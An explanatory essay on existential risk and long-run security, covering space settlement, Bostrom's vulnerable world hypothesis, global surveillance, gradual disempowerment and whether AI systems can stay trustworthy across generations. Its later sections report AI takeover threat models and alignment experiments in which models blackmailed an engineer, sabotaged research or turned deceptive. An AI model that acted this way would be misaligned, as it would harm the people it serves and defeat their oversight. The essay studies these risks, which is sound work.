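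Settling other planets would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but they make up very little of the risk. If it eliminated all natural risk, as well as the 1 in 1,000 that Ord attributes to climate change, his estimate of total existential risk this century would fall only from 16.7 to about 16.6 per cent. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would be much of an obstacle to a superintelligence able to take control of Earth. People who released a pathogen to kill everyone on Earth could presumably also send it elsewhere in the solar system. Some writers think settlement would even add to the danger by causing military conflict.

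Distance would better protect settlements around different stars. If nothing can travel faster than light, settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a threat that began in one of them. But Thorstad expects settling other stars to take many millennia, and if existential risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity's chance of surviving even five millennia is about 1 in 70,000. Advanced AI might speed up settlement, but people would first have to survive its arrival. Space settlement is more promising as a way to keep risk low after a time of perils than as a way to end one.

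### Running out of dangerous inventions

Risk might also fall because the number of possible dangerous inventions is limited. Bostrom compares technological discovery to drawing balls from an urn, where some of the balls could destroy the civilisation that draws them. If ten dangerous inventions remain and each carries a 5 per cent risk of ruin when first developed, the chance of surviving all ten is about 60 per cent, and none would then be left. If a hundred remain, the chance of surviving them all is only about 0.6 per cent.

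Nobody knows how many doublings of the technology level remain, or whether the number is finite. In the version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model closest to Jones's Russian roulette, each doubling carries the same risk if policy does not change, however long it takes. Total risk then grows without limit unless the doublings stop. They might stop because technology reaches a physical ceiling or because people decide to go no further, as the ideal planner does in Jones's model if γ is high enough.

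Some of the technologies that people fear may be impossible. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Talbot Page's observation that a suspected catastrophe of this kind has "only one 'trial'", because the hypothesis is either true or false. If there is an even chance that a feared technology is impossible, the total risk from it can never exceed one half, however many centuries pass.

Even a hard ceiling would remove only the risk from developing new technologies. Every weapon already invented would remain available, and somebody might use one in any later century. But a ceiling would also help protect against these weapons, because defenders could prepare for a fixed list of threats.

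### Handing the problem to superintelligent AI

Thorstad's case against the time of perils hypothesis does not address the possibility, which Bostrom discussed in 2014, that AI will end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity capable of managing existential risks. A footnote in *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside because Thorstad considers the questions it raises too difficult to settle within one paper. The paper therefore does not refute the version of the hypothesis in which superintelligence ends the time of perils, and that version may well matter most for existential security after advanced AI.

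If superintelligence arrived and made the world safe within a century, N would be 1. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would then be worth about 20 centuries if later risk were 0.1 per cent per century. The same proportional cut would be worth twice as much if the present risk were twice as high, so a high estimate of present risk would again be a reason to reduce it.

In *Duration of the time of perils*, Pablo quotes Shulman's reasons for expecting risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Several concern ordinary technology, such as cheap devices for detecting pathogens and local factories that could recover from a disruption. Others depend on AI. Aligned systems could block attacks by misaligned ones, and AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also expects the world to keep moving between unstable arrangements until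 it happens to reach a stable one.

Extinction is stable, as lasting safety is, so much depends on which comes first. Suppose each century carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 5 per cent chance of reaching lasting safety. The chance of ever reaching safety is then 5/(5 + 20), or 20 per cent. If the chance of reaching safety each century were 40 per cent instead, the overall chance would rise to two-thirds. A permanent tyranny would also be stable, so a stable state is not necessarily a success.

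The AI would have to reduce more than AI risk. If it removed only AI risk from Ord's total, roughly 7 per cent per century would remain, and a world that stayed at that level would be worth about 13 centuries in Thorstad's model. The AI would also have to be very reliable. If it had a 1 per cent chance of failing catastrophically each century, later risk could not be much below 1 per cent, however well it controlled everything else. The argument therefore requires AI that people can trust with this task through every later generation of systems. Its advantage over the other arguments is that a single development could reduce many different risks at once and keep them low.

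### How much the assumed shape matters

Forecasts of risk in this century give little indication of whether risk will fall later. Suppose two forecasters both put this century's risk at 20 per cent. One expects the same risk in every later century, while the other expects it to drop to 0.1 per cent per century after 2100. Over ten centuries, the total risk is 89 per cent on the first view and 21 per cent on the second.

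In 2026 Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, a question the paper calls "deliberately ill-posed". The paper compares three kinds of model. One includes a time of perils, one has civilisation moving at random between stages with different dangers, and one makes the hazard rate depend on how technological capability and governance develop. Sepulveda-Jimenez set the natural risk using Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound, then adjusted the models to fit forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

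The median estimates ran from about 1 per cent to about 49 per cent. This spread was wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and nearly all of it came from the choice of model structure. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for risk over such a long period mainly reflects the modeller's assumptions. The 1 per cent estimate is labelled "post-alignment", which suggests that it assumes a successful AI transition. If so, part of the spread arises because this estimate covers the risk after success and leaves out the likelihood of success.

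The forecasts could not settle the matter because they stop at 2100 and concern extinction, whereas the models concern collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez added a parameter relating the two, but the data barely changed it from its initial assumed value.

In a simulation by Blanco and colleagues, described in Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*, ten types of civilisation also fared very differently over a thousand years. The researchers gave them all the same background hazards, such as asteroid strikes, but varied other factors, including how fast each used up its resources. Two types, "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden", grew without interruption throughout, while "Big Brother" and "Sword of Damocles" collapsed often and early.

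## What kind of world order would be secure

Several of the arguments that risk will fall assume that somebody will be able to prevent dangerous acts, for example by banning a risky process or enforcing a ban on war. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets out the powers a civilisation would need to do this reliably, whatever people invent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn only white (beneficial) and grey (harmful or mixed) balls. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

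Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world of "easy nukes", in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would be enough. In that world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the method secret for long. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and other scientists would eventually have found the method themselves. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but they would not have found all of it. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

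According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
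- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

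### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

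In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because its submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would suffer relatively little harm, so mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted. A race to build superintelligence could create a similar problem. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

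A Type-2b vulnerability arises when many people each have a reason to do a little damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No single emitter could cause this, but nobody would gain by being the only one to stop.

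Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that even careful and well-coordinated people would overlook. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but experts do miscalculate. American scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

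### Why Bostrom wants both policing and global governance

Bostrom considers two other remedies before turning to government. Halting all technological development would cause permanent stagnation, which he would count as an existential catastrophe. Holding back only the most dangerous technologies could delay the danger, but this would not be enough if destruction remained easier than protection.

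The other possibility is to change people's motives, but this would give little protection if mass destruction were easy. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon. Suppose the number is between one and a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then lower the chance of devastation by only about 5 percentage points. Bostrom gives 5 or 10 per cent as a plausible reduction.

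Preventive policing is meant to stop these attackers before they act, since threats of punishment will not deter them. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

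Such a system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If each of the 8,000 people tried to destroy a different city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. If each attacker had a pathogen that could kill billions, police with a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping any one of them would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of stopping them all. The police would also have to repeat this success with every new generation of attackers.

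Better policing at home does not prevent a safe first strike, because the danger comes from the state itself. It may even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people. Preventing such a strike calls for global governance, meaning an institution that could order every state to dismantle its weapons and inspect for compliance. Global governance would also prevent worse global warming by compelling every state to cut emissions. This would not require universal surveillance, because emissions take time to accumulate and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

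Some dangers require both policing and global governance. If one person could make a pathogen that would kill billions, every state would have to police its own population almost perfectly. A state might refuse, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, and this would put everyone else at risk, so global governance would be needed to make sure that every state did the policing. Nobody knows what kind of vulnerability the next invention will create, so Bostrom concludes that a *general* ability to stabilise civilisation requires both.

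He also thinks it would be risky to wait until a danger appears, because a surveillance system would take years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a newly published result within days. The Cold War suggests that agreement between states can be slow even when everyone accepts the threat is real, since decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament.

Bostrom claims only that the two powers together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. They would not prevent disasters like surprising strangelets, where even a fully coordinated world would authorise the experiment that causes the disaster.

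### Devastation and existential catastrophe

By "devastation" Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic, and even the Black Death would fall short of it. The threshold is still far below existential catastrophe, because civilisation could recover. Bostrom chose a low threshold because he wanted to know when a danger would be bad enough to justify drastic new powers, and a disaster need not be permanent to justify them. He mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe but does not base his argument on it.

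Bostrom's conditions may therefore be stricter than existential security requires. A world that lost a sixth of its people every few centuries and always recovered would be vulnerable in his sense, but might never suffer an existential catastrophe. Evidence that somebody could devastate civilisation does not by itself show that existential security requires universal surveillance.

On the other hand, the world could be very insecure even if the hypothesis were false. A technology with a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction would not make devastation "extremely likely", but it would be an enormous existential risk. And a world that had closed both gaps in government could still be a permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's two powers therefore identify dangers that a secure world order would have to handle, but they do not define existential security.

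### Futures that nobody chose

A civilisation could also lose control of its future without anyone attacking it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

The rise of agriculture is the main historical example. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice.

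Something similar could happen to digital minds if they come to do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. Their owners could copy the most productive ones and modify them for their jobs, and competition would favour whatever traits made them work better. Assadi borrows an extreme version from Bostrom, in which these minds stop having conscious experiences because consciousness does not help them compete economically. Even if people later managed to halt the competition, it might already have changed the values of whoever then decided what the future should be.

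Competition does not always seem so powerful. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the restrictions might make these countries more competitive. Assadi replies that such choices may depend on unusual conditions. People today are rich enough to afford some inefficiency, and technology changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate it. Neither condition will hold if growth eventually stops.

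Assadi identifies three possible remedies:

- A **world government** could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but have bad long-run effects.
- **Strong multilateral coordination** would let separate states agree not to adopt such practices.
- A **strong defensive advantage** would let each group ignore its competitors, because they could not conquer it.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability must be at least:

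P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who put these at 80, 60 and 70 per cent would have to put the chance of an evolutionary future at at least 34 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to be 99 per cent sure that at least one remedy will exist. These figures assume that humanity does not first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI. With a 20 per cent chance of either happening, the 34 per cent would fall to about 27.

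Assadi says the remedies could make choice possible, but does not claim that any of them guarantees it. For example, a world government might not forbid the harmful practices.

### Gradual disempowerment

AI could bring about an evolutionary future within existing institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper observes that economies and governments serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in those roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people.

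A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to firms that let AI make decisions faster and more cheaply. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, so without redistribution, people who lost their wages would also lose most of their spending power. Governments face similar pressure from foreign rivals. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies no longer depends on its citizens' prosperity, much as some oil-rich states can ignore the prosperity of their citizens. Replacing police and soldiers with AI would make the state depend on its citizens even less.

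Losses in one area can spread to others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which helps them replace still more people. At first, humans might remain rich while losing influence. Later, they might be unable to afford land, energy or even food. Neither of Bostrom's measures of devastation would register the earlier stage, because nobody would have to die and output might be growing rapidly. But if the loss of influence were permanent, it could still be an existential catastrophe.

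Assadi's remedies would help less than one might hope. A world government would end the rivalry between states, but governments have other reasons to automate. AI officials are cheap and, if the state can control them, do not build power bases of their own. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a remedy may only move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone with the proceeds, it protects people from the market but gains economic power over them. A treaty between governments might preserve some jobs for humans, but it would depend on governments that no longer needed their citizens. A strong defensive advantage might protect a regime from its own people as well as from foreign rivals. All three of Assadi's remedies give somebody the power to choose the future, but not necessarily the population as a whole.

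Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out resistance. Its feedback always makes matters worse, whereas real societies also react against changes they dislike. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Fear of losing power to AI might therefore cause political conflict long before AI had taken over most work, and Jedlička expects that this conflict could be highly disruptive. The objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Strikes and mass protests work best while employers and governments still need people, so the timing of any resistance would be crucial.

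### Necessary, sufficient or neither

None of these five conditions is necessary for dealing with every danger or sufficient for dealing with them all. For each condition, the table gives one case where it is not needed and one where it is not enough.

| Condition | A problem people can solve without it | A problem it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive policing | Worse global warming | A safe first strike |
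| Global governance | A home-made weapon that every state is willing and able to police | Surprising strangelets |
| World government | Damage to the ozone layer | Competition between rival states if it later breaks up |
| Strong multilateral coordination | Pressure on remote islanders to take up farming | A pathogen released by someone the police fail to catch |
| Strong defensive advantage | Overfishing in a shared fishery | A state that no longer needs its citizens |

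Assadi gives several of these cases. States limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along one spot each day. They could enforce the rules themselves because everyone could see who was fishing where. Enforcement is much harder when the dangerous activity is secret.

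Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life without any agreement with farmers, because farmers could not reach them. This protection lasted only until ships could make the journey. A world government might also be temporary. Even if it lasted a million years before splitting into competing states, it would have governed for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

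Assadi's weaker claim, that humanity needs at least one of the three remedies to choose its future, is harder to refute. But choosing the future is different from existential security, because an unchosen future is an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroys most of what humanity could have achieved. Almost nobody chose agriculture, and it made early farmers' lives worse, yet it eventually led to a world in which most people are richer and live longer than nearly all their ancestors. Assadi thinks an unchosen future could plausibly be a catastrophe, because the traits that win competitions need not be the ones that make a future good, but leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

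Even all five conditions together would not be sufficient. A world that met them could still be destroyed by an experiment its inhabitants believed was safe, or fall under a permanent tyranny.

### Does the urn contain a black ball?

In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had not seen a data series showing that guns, germs and computer hacking were giving individuals ever more destructive power, as many people in the technology industry believed. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. Heavier weapons also needed large support teams.

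This is useful evidence against a steady rise in danger, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from trends in the power of explosives before 1930. The evidence is also several years old, and AI may now give individuals skills that used to require a team.

Hanson also warns that lawyers consider it unwise to base law on extreme cases, and he suspects the same is true of policy about the future. Stronger government may cause as many unlikely disasters as it prevents, and Bostrom looks for new examples only of those it would prevent. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves the disadvantages aside and that his argument is one consideration to weigh against others. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

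That probability is very hard to estimate. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technologies making the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if the world remains semi-anarchic. No ordinary experiment could decide between the two, because they concern all possible future technologies. An invention that ended civilisation would refute the friendly hypothesis, but it would not show that the disaster had been almost inevitable.

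A long history without a black ball does not show that none exists, either. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the whole landscape alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they understood the chemistry, and by then a fire would be easy to start. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

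### Would the cure be worse?

Liberal critics object that universal surveillance would be dangerous even if there is some technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. Bostrom himself acknowledges that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and that a captured world government might never permit an alternative. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state would be unusually stable because there would be no other countries for it to compare unfavourably with or fall behind.

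A government with the power to prevent catastrophe may also fail to use it well. Many governments, for example, subsidise fossil fuels, although they could already reduce the harm by stopping. Bostrom calls the problem of a safe first strike trivial to solve once effective global governance exists, but "effective" has to mean that the authority both can and will act in the common interest.

Surveillance might create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises people and so enlarges the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If surveillance stopped 90 per cent of attackers but made five times as many people want to attack, half the original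 number would still get through.

Ćirković supports the idea with this fictional case and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, not with measurements of how surveillance changes the number of potential attackers. Bostrom's reasoning about motives also makes the idea less important. If halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk only slightly, doubling it would also have only a small effect, though a regime that multiplied it a hundredfold would be much more dangerous.

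As an alternative, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify those that would devastate civilization and avoid developing them. Such a map could make narrower controls possible, but it might also help attackers find the dangerous technologies.

Nielsen finds Bostrom's panopticon alarming but asks whether a different kind of surveillance could protect liberty as well as prevent catastrophe. This "provably beneficial surveillance" would have very strong guarantees, backed by mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. Bostrom similarly suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, with each seeing only the information it needs. Most past surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so there may be plenty of room for improvement. But nobody has shown that a system could be intrusive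 enough to catch almost every attacker and still be safe in the hands of a bad government.

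## AI systems that stay trustworthy through successive generations

Policing and global governance would do little good if the AI systems running them turned against humanity. Lasting security therefore also depends on an *alignment condition*: no AI system able to seize control tries to, and this stays true of every later system, including those that AI designs.

The condition has to cover groups of AI systems as well as single ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, points out that no group of humans ever conspired to take over the planet, yet humans became its dominant species. AI systems with different aims could likewise end up collectively holding all the power. The condition also covers a system that seizes control on its maker's orders. Carlsmith would not say that such a system had "gone rogue", a term he reserves for power-seeking that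 neither the user nor the designer intended. The condition does not rule out people willingly handing over power, so a world could meet it and still undergo gradual disempowerment.

An AI system can be safe because it is unable to seize control or because it is unwilling to. As systems become more capable, safety depends more on their being unwilling, which is harder to test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls situations in which rogue behaviour could succeed "dangerous inputs". Developers can safely observe a system only when it has no real chance of taking over, so they must infer what it would do if it had one.

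### Solving, avoiding and handling the problem

Carlsmith's analysis starts from two goals. One is safety, meaning that rogue AI systems do not become the dominant actors on Earth. The other is access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. Pursuing these benefits can endanger safety.

People *solve* the alignment problem if they build superintelligent agents, remain safe, and learn to use the agents' main beneficial abilities safely. They *avoid* the problem if they do not build such agents, which is the situation today. They *handle* it if they build the agents and remain safe but can use them only in restricted ways, for example only for mathematical research.

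Avoiding or handling the problem doesn't necessarily mean giving up the benefits, because narrower AI systems, or fast ones only slightly more capable than humans, might provide most of them. If they don't, much of the benefit would be lost, an outcome Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure" and would accept if necessary.

Each of these routes could still fail later. An earlier version of the essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, notes that unless people who avoid the problem prevent anyone from ever building superintelligent agents, they will eventually either handle the problem or fail. Handling it may not last either, because the owners of a superintelligence restricted to mathematics will be tempted to use it for other things. And one developer might solve the problem after another developer's rogue system has escaped.

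Carlsmith calls lasting freedom from loss of control "permanent safety". He does not count it as part of solving the alignment problem, and suspects that people who seek it are trying to control the future too much. In his view, it would be enough for now to get safe, superintelligent help, which people could then use to make later systems safe. This division of labour is sensible, since nobody today can work out how to align the most powerful systems that will ever exist. But existential security still requires every later system to be safe, so later people and AI systems would have to do most of the work.

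### Fifty generations

Suppose each generation of AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing catastrophically, given that all earlier generations were trustworthy. The chance that fifty generations in a row are trustworthy is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the risk per generation would have to be about 0.2 per cent.

How the risk changes from one generation to the next matters more than its starting level. The table shows the chance that every generation stays trustworthy if the first generation's risk is 1 per cent.

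| Risk in each later generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous risk | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| A tenth lower than before | 93.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Unchanged | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0 |
| A twentieth higher than before | 88.1% | 11.5% | 0 |

These figures are for a single chain. If ten developers each ran a chain with a constant 1 per cent risk per generation, and failures were independent and any one was fatal, the chance of getting through fifty generations would be 0.7 per cent.

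However, the calculation assumes that every generation brings a new risk. The 1 per cent might instead be the chance that a single alignment method, used for every generation, doesn't work at all. In that case, there would be a 99 per cent chance that it worked for all of them. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because a method that works on today's systems may fail on more capable ones.

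### What could make the errors shrink or grow

AI can do safety research, which is one reason to hope that errors will shrink. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes asking the company's model Claude to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, such as violations of privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained the models without human help. It improved scores on the chosen benchmarks for all ten kinds without making the models less capable. However, Anthropic also calls it "enormously challenging" to measure whether alignment research has succeeded, rather than just count known failures.

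Trusted systems could also check their successors. Suppose one new design in ten is untrustworthy and the previous generation detects nine out of ten of these. Each generation then has a 1 per cent risk of an untrustworthy design going undetected. The checks or the designs would have to keep improving for the total risk across generations to level off below 100 per cent.

Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can be in a "basin of corrigibility", meaning that they want to help keep later systems safe and useful even if their own values are imperfect. Small errors would then tend to disappear instead of accumulating. If such systems did not know how to build a more capable successor safely, they could also warn people.

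*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the first AI systems to match humans might try to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they knew how to align it, since it could threaten them too. A commenter replied that there was no reason to expect AI systems to be so attached to their current values. If they were, they might preserve bad values too. In the essay's main scenario, AI systems care just enough about humanity to keep it alive, and they prevent their descendants from caring any less, but they leave humanity only a tiny share of the universe's resources.

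Several things could make the errors grow. A successor might be too capable for its predecessor to judge. Developers under competitive pressure might skip slow or expensive checks. Small mistakes in training can also have wide effects. For example, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it deceptive and lead it to give harmful advice on other subjects.

Two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if their earlier training differed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) showed this with models that had first been trained on documents describing different principles for an AI to follow. A developer who repeats a model's alignment training on its successor therefore cannot assume that the successor will have the same values.

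### Is permanent control impossible?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to reconstruct the argument from a podcast interview. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. Controlling superintelligence for ever would require a "perpetual safety machine", which is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.
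2. It would be like writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs, and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Nobody has ever managed this with complex software.
3. AI systems will keep learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will encounter malicious people.
4. Mathematical proofs about software can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the software modifies itself. Such a system could also store some of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about its behaviour would last.
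5. An existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

Most of this could be true without ruling out lasting security. It shows that some chance of failure will always remain, but the finite-sum condition can still be met if that chance shrinks quickly enough with each generation. In the first row of the table, every generation has some chance of failing, yet there is a 98 per cent chance that none ever does.

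The comparison with perpetual motion is also weak, because no known law rules out AI systems that remain trustworthy in the way that physics rules out perpetual motion. And a system does not need to be free of bugs, because most bugs would not lead to a takeover.

Yampolskiy's argument better supports the claim that the risk cannot fall below some minimum. If AI systems never stop modifying themselves and attackers never stop looking for weaknesses, some risk may return with each generation. A minimum risk of 1 in 10,000 per generation would leave a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through fifty generations, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through ten thousand, which at one generation a year is the length of MacAskill's long reflection.

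This minimum would matter less if people or AI systems eventually stopped making new generations and kept using a design they trusted. Rushby's point that a program without faults never fails could then apply, which it could not if the program kept rewriting itself. But the design would still have to withstand attackers, and people would have to resist replacing it.

Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, thinks such risks are overstated and manageable. He expects people to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Koçak and colleagues find that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. If people could recover from nine failures in ten, a 1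 per cent failure rate would mean a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe per generation, and the chance of getting through fifty generations would rise to 95 per cent. But if the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent, catastrophe would still become almost certain over enough generations.

Someone who accepts Yampolskiy's conclusion might decide that humanity should never build superintelligence. But that would require a ban that nobody ever breaks, which may be no easier to guarantee than permanent control of a superintelligence.

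### What recent alignment research shows

The track record of AI systems is still too short to estimate the risk that a new generation will be untrustworthy. Even if conditions never changed, about 300 generations in a row would have to be trustworthy before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of generations would fail. The evidence from 2026 covers only a few generations, and probably none of those systems could have seized control.

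Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied whether alignment training carries over to new situations. They placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1 per cent.

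The most efficient training material was quite different from the tests: conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. It produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. In other experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of the documents lasted through a further stage of training.

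Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to encourage beneficial traits. The models then behaved better in apparently unrelated areas and became harder to make harmful through hostile prompts or further training. This is evidence that a model's good behaviour can survive some changes to that model, but not that it would carry over to an entirely new one.

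The 1 per cent in Kutasov and colleagues' tests measures how often a model gives in to certain temptations, not the risk per generation. A model that gave in to 1 per cent of a million such temptations would do so 10,000 times, though most of these acts might be far less serious than an attempt to seize control.

Good test results can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues say that even a score of zero does not guarantee safety, and that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable.

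Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, where some methods worked much better than others. But to trust a new generation, a developer would need to know in advance which methods would work on it.

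Understanding how a model works might show why it would not try to seize control, even in situations that nobody had tested. Interpretability researchers seek this understanding by studying what happens inside models. Lindsey's team had aimed for a complete explanation, but this proved difficult, and they now concentrate on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from the same goal, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

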